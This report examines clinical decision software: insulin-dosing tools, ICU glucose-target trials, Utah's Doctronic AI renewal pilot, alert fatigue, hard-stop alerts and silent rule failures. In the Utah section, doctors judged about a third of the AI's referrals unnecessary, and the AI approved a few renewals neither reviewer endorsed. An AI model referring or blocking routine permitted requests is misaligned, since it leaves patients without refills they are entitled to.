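The software responded to all 11 episodes of low blood sugar in its group by reducing the insulin dose, and neither group had a severe episode. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If none of 16 patients has a severe episode in eight weeks, the true risk over that period could still be as high as 17%.

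The number of dose changes probably explains most of the benefit. Both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times during the trial, so patients in usual care had few chances to get a new dose. A nurse who phoned every three days and applied the same rule might have done as well as the speaker. Nayak and colleagues point out that blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit. They also note that gaps in a log could mean either that patients missed their insulin or that they didn't record it.

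The code was the same for all 16 patients, but clinicians had to change the protocol for four of them within two months. For three patients they altered settings such as the target range or the maximum dose, and for the fourth they raised the dose.

An earlier, larger trial made a fairer comparison. *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Bergenstal and colleagues, 2019) followed 181 patients for six months. Both groups had regular support from health professionals, and one also had a handheld device that adjusted their insulin doses. HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point with the device and by 0.3 without it. Glucose readings below 54 mg/dL were equally common in both groups, at 0.29 a month.

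More sophisticated software does not always do better. A systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin at every meal. Participants used a calculator that learned from their past doses for 12 weeks and an ordinary calculator for another 12. Among the only 33 people analyzed, the learning version did not increase the time blood sugar spent in range. Participants accepted 79% of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 94% from the ordinary calculator, so the trial does not establish how well the learning version would have worked if they had followed it more closely.

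### Tight glucose control, a target that evidence overturned

These trials measured how well software brought patients to a target, but did not test whether the target was right. Intensive care units took two decades to find out whether their own target was right.

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even if they don't have diabetes. In *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients*, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2001) randomized 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, to two blood sugar targets. Nurses kept one group between 80 and 110 mg/dL, the normal fasting range. They gave the other group insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dL, and aimed for 180 to 200. Deaths in intensive care were 4.6% in the first group and 8.0% in the second, or one fewer death for every 29 patients treated to the lower range. Hospitals elsewhere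 began to adopt that range.

*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) tested tight glucose control in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals. Staff treating both groups followed dosing algorithms on a secure website. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% under conventional control, or one extra death for every 38 patients treated with tight control.

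One explanation was that tight control was poorly executed. Blood sugar in the tight group averaged 115, slightly above the target range, and fell severely low in 6.8% of patients, compared with 0.5% in the other group. Someone who still believed in the target could argue that better software would reach it without the severe lows and so restore the benefit.

The Leuven group ran that test in a trial called TGC-fast, reported in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst and colleagues, 2023). A computer algorithm, LOGIC-Insulin, guided the doses in the tight group. To address another possible explanation for the conflict, doctors withheld early intravenous feeding from both groups. The Leuven patients in 2001 had received a lot of sugar by drip soon after admission, which may have made high blood sugar more harmful or insulin more useful.

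| Trial | Patients | Deaths, tight control | Deaths, looser control | Severe lows, tight control | Severe lows, looser control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Berghe, 2001 | 1,548 | 4.6% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 6,104 | 27.5% | 24.9% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| TGC-fast, 2023 | 9,230 | 10.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

(Deaths are those in intensive care for 2001 and those within 90 days for the two later trials. A severe low is a reading of about 40 mg/dL or less.)

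The software controlled blood sugar as intended. Median morning blood sugar was 107 mg/dL in the tight-control group and 140 in the other, and severe low blood sugar was rare in both. But patients under tight control did not leave intensive care sooner, and they were no more likely to survive. They seemed to have fewer serious kidney and liver problems, so the lower target may have some benefit, though not the one hospitals had adopted it for.

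A hospital therefore has to check separately whether the software follows its target accurately and whether the target is correct. Suppose a hospital had programmed the 80 to 110 range into a dosing calculator in 2005. All the calculator's performance measures, such as the share of readings in range, would have looked just as good the month after NICE-SUGAR as the month before. The rule was outdated by then, and the more closely staff followed it, the more patients they exposed to a target that appeared to increase deaths.

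Hospitals were slow to respond to NICE-SUGAR. Niven and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, examined records from 113 American units between 2001 and 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. After it, the share rose by about 1.7% a quarter, and it did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. The study measured blood sugar rather than written policies, and some patients reach the range without insulin, so it can't show how many hospitals kept the old protocol. The main American diabetes and endocrinology associations moved much faster, recommending 140 to 180 mg/dL for most of these patients within months of NICE-SUGAR.

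That is still the usual hospital range, according to Gerwer, Bacani and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management*. They describe one hospital programme in which structured insulin order sets and dosing algorithms cut the share of patient-days with low blood sugar from 3.8% to 2.6%, and the share with uncontrolled blood sugar from 37.8% to 30.1%. Many order sets include a protocol that lets a nurse treat low blood sugar without waiting for a doctor. The nurse gives 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, checks again after 15 minutes, and repeats until the reading recovers. This protocol doesn't depend on the hospital's chosen target, so it can stay fixed. The target should be stored as a single setting, and someone should be responsible for reading new trials and able to change it.

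### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system interviews the patient and judges whether clinical guidelines support another supply. Although a renewal looks even simpler than an insulin adjustment because the dose stays the same, this task involves more than the fixed calculation that the Stanford speaker talks patients through.

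State law normally allows only licensed professionals to decide whether to renew a prescription. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to suspend some rules temporarily so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months. During that time, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain rules on telehealth and on who may authorize a prescription. Under the agreement, patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

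A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy dispensing records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If it finds nothing wrong, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

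The agreement lists 192 drugs, among them blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Insulin is therefore excluded, although it has the best-tested protocol. The laboratory exclusion is applied loosely, since the list includes metformin and thyroid hormone, and the memo gives kidney tests for metformin and thyroid function tests as examples of results that a fuller record would supply.

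Under the original three-phase plan, a doctor would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, check every renewal after it got there for the next 1,000, and then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, the first phase now requires at least 2,250 checked prescriptions instead of 250.

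The change matters because 250 cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm someone, there is a 78% chance that a run of 250 contains no such case. A reviewer who later samples 5% to 10% of renewals would miss most of the harmful ones.

### What the doctors who checked the AI found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the referrals too cautious.

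A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found approval appropriate in 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. Out of every 100 requests, then, the AI would have approved 72, including about two that neither doctor endorsed. It would have referred 28, about nine of them unnecessarily.

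These figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and it doesn't come up in the interview, the doctor and the AI will agree on the renewal and both be wrong. The barcode scan in San Francisco had a similar weakness.

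About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

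There was little evidence about renewals before the launch either. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits someone. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the program started.

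### The dispute over physician review

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The 11 of its 14 members who signed argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

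The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answers the objection only for the first phase. The pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving every renewal, and the Board's argument was mainly about what happens after they do.

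In May the Office offered a better defence, arguing that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the Board implied. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can already supply an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. Delay can also harm patients, since studies link missed medication to around 125,000 American deaths a year. But the Office also acknowledged a weakness in this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know her, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness.

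The Office decided not to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that the company encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason when they decline. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from it, although the AI has the least information about them.

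Alan Smith, who chairs the Board, pointed out to Perrone that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. It kept the blood thinners but proposed stricter conditions. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned procedures, and any positive answer would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and a review twice a year after that.

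Other objections concern the evidence needed to remove the doctor and who is liable if something goes wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to work independently, and it opposed autonomous renewals without independent evidence. The state found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and proposed deleting it. The Office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to insure against harm caused by the AI.

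Seven months into the pilot, a doctor was still checking every renewal. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help the nine patients in every 100 whom the AI refers unnecessarily, but only if the AI still refers the 19 who do need a doctor. The 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the Office had said that continuing would require a new decision. That month, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state had approved three more health pilots. One company in the program, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, which goes well beyond repeating a doctor's earlier decision.

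### Which parts of a renewal are fixed

Much of a prescription renewal follows a fixed protocol. Software can confirm the patient's identity, check that the drug is on the list, match the dose to the latest dispensing record, limit the supply to 90 days, and count the refills since the last visit. Each check has a right answer, and a programmer can set the software to block the renewal when one fails.

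It takes judgment to decide whether the drug still helps, whether a new cough is a side effect, or whether last year's kidney test is recent enough. The conditions for blood thinners replace some of these judgments with fixed rules, but these rules send more patients to a doctor. Other judgments depend on facts that no dispensing record contains. For example, a specialist may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still appears active.

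Medical advice also changes while a prescription stays the same. Aspirin is on Doctronic's list for preventing cardiovascular disease. The US Preventive Services Task Force revised its advice in 2022 to suggest that people taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke consider stopping at around 75. Suppose a 76-year-old woman has taken aspirin for that purpose since 2015. Her identity, drug and dose all match, and she feels well. The AI isn't allowed to change her treatment, so it can only renew the prescription or refer her to a doctor. It will refer her only if someone has built the newer advice into it.

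## Alert fatigue and the trial of a near-mandatory warfarin alert

Most alerts work only if a clinician reads them. In San Francisco, a doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed a correct warning of the overdose. A hospital can respond by making important alerts harder to dismiss or by showing fewer alerts. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a harder-to-dismiss alert in a randomized trial, but they ended the trial early because four patients got a needed drug late or not at all.

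### How alert fatigue arises

Suppose a doctor sees 50 alerts in a week and only one of them matters. A doctor with perfect judgment would override the other 49, an override rate of 98%. A doctor who dismisses 90% of alerts at random without reading them would have a lower override rate, but also a 90% chance of dismissing the one that matters.

Doctors understandably pick up the habit of dismissing alerts. If the important ones arrive at random, there is a 13% chance that the next 100 alerts will include none, and the irrelevant ones take little time to close. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. A clinician could hardly read the message, look up the patient's blood tests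 and reconsider the order in that time.

Many irrelevant alerts come from rules that use too little information about the patient. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) lists flaws found in earlier studies, including pregnancy warnings for men, allergy warnings triggered by a side effect rather than an allergy, and an alert meant for the last day of a hospital stay that appeared every day because nobody could predict which day would be the last.

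Other alerts are relevant but come at the wrong moment or reach the wrong person. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that a reminder to check the home medicines of patients being admitted also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority just then. Another reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A correct alert would be no more effective there than among fatigued staff.

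### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Recent figures are similar for drug-interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across individual studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and reported a rate of 90%.

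But an override does not always mean that the doctor ignored the advice. A doctor who reads a warning about two drugs, prescribes both and orders extra blood tests may have done what the alert recommended, and the software still records an override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In 33% of the overrides they gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended, so in about 60% they said they were following the advice. Some of them surely were, and others may have chosen the reason that was quickest to select. O'Sullivan's team also found that reasons like "Will monitor" reveal little about fatigue.

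A better measure than the override rate is the share of overrides that expert reviewers judge inappropriate. In the studies O'Sullivan's team collected, this ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If doctors override 80 of 100 alerts, anywhere from about three to more than 70 of those overrides could be inappropriate.

An inappropriate override does not prove alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. In one study they discuss, clinicians made the most inappropriate overrides on drug-interaction alerts but overrode other kinds more often. Those clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, stating the severity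 more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts. Ray's team proposes measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires experts to judge samples of alerts repeatedly, which is much more work than counting clicks.

### The Philadelphia trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the gap between too low a dose and too high a dose is narrow. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose, slows the breakdown of warfarin in the body, so a patient who takes both is much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this is one of very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter. The interaction was therefore as good a candidate as any for an alert that is hard to dismiss.

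Strom and colleagues ran the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 and published it in 2010. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. The software responded when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together. In the intervention group, the clinician saw a message that the order could not be processed, and could get past it only by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia or by phoning a pharmacist. The control group received the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the interaction.

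The trial report describes its alert as a "nearly hard stop". *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, defines hard stops to include alerts that only a third party can lift, so the trial's alert comes very close to being one.

The university's ethics board at first objected that the trial would be unfair to the control group because the new alert was obviously better. It later allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored patients for harm.

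The alert had a large effect on orders. The desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, followed 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering in the intervention group were about an eighth of those in the control group (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

The monitoring then found four patients in the intervention group who had received a drug late or not at all. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a post by the physician who blogs as doctorrw, gives the details from the full paper. One patient started the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never received it. The other two started warfarin one day and three days late. The trial ended in February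 2007, after about six of its planned seven months. Penn Medicine said that none of the four patients was harmed. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), the hospitals abandoned the alert and kept the pharmacists' phone calls.

Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial's main measure can't detect such mistakes because it counts any failure to reorder within ten minutes as a success, whether the doctor switched to a safer antibiotic or got paged, forgot the call and left the patient with no antibiotic. Some of the 57.2% may therefore have been mistakes.

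If the intervention group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, it would have dropped about 26 of the 194. It dropped 111, or 85 more, and four patients had their treatment delayed or missed, about one for every 21 extra orders dropped. The trial did not measure patient outcomes, so we don't know whether preventing these orders justified the delayed and missed treatment. That depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled and how badly. David Bates, a patient-safety researcher in Boston, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the antibiotic delays were the most worrying, because the drug is the best treatment for some serious infections. He thought the delay put those patients in more danger than the interaction would have.

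### Exceptions that the rule missed

Whether a patient should take both drugs depends on facts that the rule did not use, such as how serious the infection is, whether another antibiotic would work, and whether the doctor plans to test the patient's clotting every day. Doctorrw notes that doctors can combine the drugs if they test often, which is easy in a hospital. About 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals received both, Strom said, and some needed to, for instance because they had HIV. The rule was still ideal for automation by the usual tests, because its two inputs were both drug names and it rested on pharmacology that has not changed. The software also did what its designers intended.

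The designers had foreseen one exception, the prevention of pneumocystis pneumonia, and built it in. They could have added another for patients whose specialists had recommended the antibiotic. But a doctor in a hurry can use each new exception to get past the alert quickly, and with enough of them the hard stop becomes as easy to bypass as an ordinary alert.

A hard stop on doses as extreme as the one in the San Francisco case needs almost no exceptions. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases of that kind, such as an order for a pregnant woman to receive isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. It also matters whether the patient can safely wait while the doctor sorts out a mistaken block. A three-day delay is safe for someone with acne but may not be for someone with a serious infection.

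Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used a milder obstacle, requiring doctors to type a password to override a drug interaction alert, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Typing a password takes more thought than one click, and the doctor can still finish the order without phoning anyone.

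### A hard stop after the guidance changes

The advice about the warfarin interaction is stable, but hospitals also build hard stops on advice that changes. Until April 2016, the US label for metformin, the most common diabetes tablet, ruled out the drug for men with a blood creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre or more, a sign of weak kidneys. The FDA then replaced this limit with one based on estimated kidney function, which also accounts for age. The old limit would have ruled out metformin for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6, but his estimated kidney function is around 50, above the new cut-off of 45 for starting the drug.

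Suppose a hospital had programmed the old limit and did not update it. If the rule produced an ordinary alert, doctors who knew the new advice would dismiss it, and the rise in overrides might lead someone to review the rule. If the rule was a hard stop, some doctors would phone the pharmacy and others would prescribe a different drug. The hospital's data would then show nearly perfect compliance with a limit that the FDA had dropped.

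A hospital is therefore less likely to notice an outdated hard stop than an outdated ordinary alert, and the hard stop's outdated advice affects more patients. It would make sense to review hard stops more often than other alerts, name someone responsible for each one, and record every exemption request and the reason for it. Several similar requests may be the only sign that the guidance has changed.

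### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

The other remedy is to show fewer alerts. In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts in use, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Only 42,982 of these appearances interrupted the clinician, and clinicians accepted 9.1% of those. In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe how the hospital asked its doctors, nurses and pharmacists to improve the alerts in a contest called Clickbusters.

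Participants each picked an alert and reviewed it in ten steps. They read its logic, the data on how often it appeared and how often clinicians accepted it, and the history of past changes. They then looked at cases from the user's side, including the comments clinicians had typed when overriding the alert, and checked the current medical evidence. Next they decided whether the alert should exist at all and how to improve it, and discussed their proposal with the people responsible. Finally, they made the change in a separate copy of the software, tested and released it, and evaluated the result. Participants earned more points for alerts that appeared often or had complicated logic, and the top three in each round won a golden mouse trophy.

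The evidence check is the step most likely to catch an outdated rule. Outside the contest, Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews every alert at least once every two years, according to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022).

Over two rounds of about three months each, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Alerts fell by 71,227 a week, or about 15%, after the team allowed for the general drop in alerts during the pandemic. (There were only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week to begin with, so VUMC News was wrong to describe all 71,227 as interruptive.) One unnecessary alert about chronic care management, identified by a primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts, accounted for 40,813 of the reduction. Changing or turning off the other 51 alerts reduced the total by only about 6%.

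Some of those smaller changes may still have been worth more to patients. One participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker next to the reading in the chart, which keeps the information without the interruption. Another improved the accuracy and readability of a warning about giving live vaccines to patients with weak immune systems. McCoy's team counted alerts but did not measure patients' health, so the study can't show whether either change prevented harm.

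The programme's leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and participants spent from two hours to more than twenty on it.

### Using AI to refine alerts

Language models could do some of this work. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), Vanderbilt researchers asked ChatGPT how to improve seven alerts that people had already reviewed in Clickbusters. Clinicians rated its suggestions alongside the human ones, and nine of the 20 highest-rated came from ChatGPT. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), researchers used a language model to summarize clinicians' override comments, which a Clickbusters participant would have had to read one by one. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026), Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues had several models write a set of triage rules from scratch.

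A different approach is to look in the patient's own record for evidence that an alert is wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, applies this to allergies. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy but she has since taken a penicillin without a reaction, the software can flag the allergy alert as probably false. This is safer than judging an alert by how often doctors dismiss it, because it relies on what happened to the patient.

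Machine-learning systems that decide which alerts to hide often learn from clinicians' past responses, and the allergy paper warns that they may repeat poor decisions. For example, when doctors dismiss nine alerts in ten at random, the one alert in 50 that matters has the same 90% dismissal rate as the other 49, so a system trained on those doctors' records would not learn to single it out. The paper also notes that such systems often learn from a single organization's data and may not work well elsewhere.

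### The risk of removing a useful alert

The risk of removing an alert depends on how much good the alert was doing. For drug-interaction alerts, the evidence of benefit is weak. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harm from the interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or some harm. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes.

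*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, is more favourable. It covers more kinds of alert, and most of the studies that reported patient outcomes found a benefit. The evidence was especially persuasive for alerts about adjusting doses to kidney function, although it came from one study. But in another study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. A hospital that wants fewer alerts would do better to remove drug interaction alerts before kidney dosing alerts.

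Even a good filter will remove some alerts that matter. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 alerts a month, of which 200 matter, adopts a filter that removes 80% of the irrelevant alerts and 10% of the important ones. That leaves 2,140 alerts, of which one in 12 matters instead of one in 50. If doctors used to heed only 10% of the important alerts, or 20 a month, they need to heed 11% of the remaining 180 for patients to be no worse off. If they used to heed 80%, or 160 a month, they now need to heed 89%. The filter is probably worth using where doctors ignore nearly all alerts, but probably not where they already heed most of the important ones, and the override rate can be about the same in both hospitals.

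It is also unclear how much more attention doctors pay to alerts when they see fewer of them. In the 2024 meta-analysis, doctors overrode about 90% of interaction alerts, even though some of the hospitals had already cut the number of alerts substantially.

Mistakenly removing an alert is hard to detect afterwards, because there are no longer any overrides for the software to record and a patient's bleed looks like a complication of warfarin. Marcilly's team recommends considering removal of alerts that are frequently overridden and of little value, but keeping relevant ones even for specialists. A hospital can hide an alert but keep its rule running in the background to list the patients who would have triggered it. A pharmacist can then check the list for a few months and restore the alert if those patients are coming to harm.

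## Alerts that failed unnoticed at Brigham and Women's Hospital

An alert can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's outpatient record system. He opened the records of several test patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, for more than a year without a thyroid test. The system should have suggested the test, but no alert appeared because of a fault that was more than three years old.

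In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced this failure and three others at the hospital. None of the four arose from a change in medical advice. They show that a rule can stop working even when nobody has reason to revise it, which bears on the claim that fixed protocols are safer to automate.

### A drug gets a new code

Amiodarone often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. The rule applied to patients who had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid result from the past year.

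The record system identified each drug by an internal number. In November 2009 the number for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old number in their records, so the alert still appeared for them, but not for patients who started the drug after the change.

For the first year this made no difference, because new patients were not yet due for a test. After that, alerts gradually became less frequent as patients with the old number stopped the drug and others started it under the new one. A doctor might see the alert for one patient and have no reason to suspect that it was missing for another.

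The day after the demonstration, staff corrected the rule to look for both numbers. Wright's team estimated the number of lost alerts by fitting a linear model to daily counts from periods when the alert worked, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, but only 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 29%. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The team did not report how many patients missed a test, and some doctors would have ordered it without a reminder.

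Regular checks with a test patient might not have caught this fault. A test patient created in 2008 would have had amiodarone listed under the old number, so the alert would have appeared at every check.

### A rule edited by mistake

After the amiodarone case, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They found that the reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for children aged one, three and four continued normally. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children.

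The team had trouble finding out why. Staff were supposed to record every edit to a rule in a separate database, but it showed no change to this rule since 2006. The record software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to tell what had changed and when. The team eventually had to retrieve old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule.

Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, and left both empty. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never trigger. The team suspects that a staff member meant to edit a different rule. Any testing would then have focused on that other rule, and the hospital had no routine for retesting rules that weren't meant to change. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording it, so we don't know whether that person realized the reminder had been missing.

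The reminder covered children between 23 and 29 months old, and the failure lasted 850 days, or about 28 months. Children who reached 23 months during roughly the first 22 months of the failure passed through the whole age range without a reminder. The reminder for three-year-olds still worked, so it could prompt a late test for many of these children.

### When too many alerts appear

The other two malfunctions produced extra alerts, and users complained about both almost immediately. One began with an upgrade of the record software, in which a programmer had added a command to stop variables with the same name in different parts of the code from clashing. Nobody expected this to affect the alerts, but the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. Across the hospital, 1,240,017 alerts appeared, compared with the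 380,835 the model predicted.

The other involved a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule identified these drugs through a separate service that sorted drugs into classes. In 2012, after the server running this service restarted, a database fault made the service report that no drugs were antiplatelets. Every patient with coronary artery disease then appeared not to be taking one, and a doctor who followed the reminder without checking could have prescribed a second antiplatelet drug. Users reported the problem quickly, but the technical teams took weeks to find the cause.

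| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | Drug's internal number changed | 3 years 3 months | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | Mistaken edit | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Review of past counts |
| Reminders of all kinds | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | User reports |
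| Antiplatelet drugs | Fault in an outside service | 19 days | 69,592 extra | User reports |

The failures that removed alerts lasted years, while those that added alerts lasted days or weeks. A doctor can see that a reminder for a baby's mammogram is wrong, but when a reminder is missing, there is nothing on the screen to report. Even when users knew about a malfunction, the hospital's software developers and patient-safety leaders mostly did not.

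### How common such failures are

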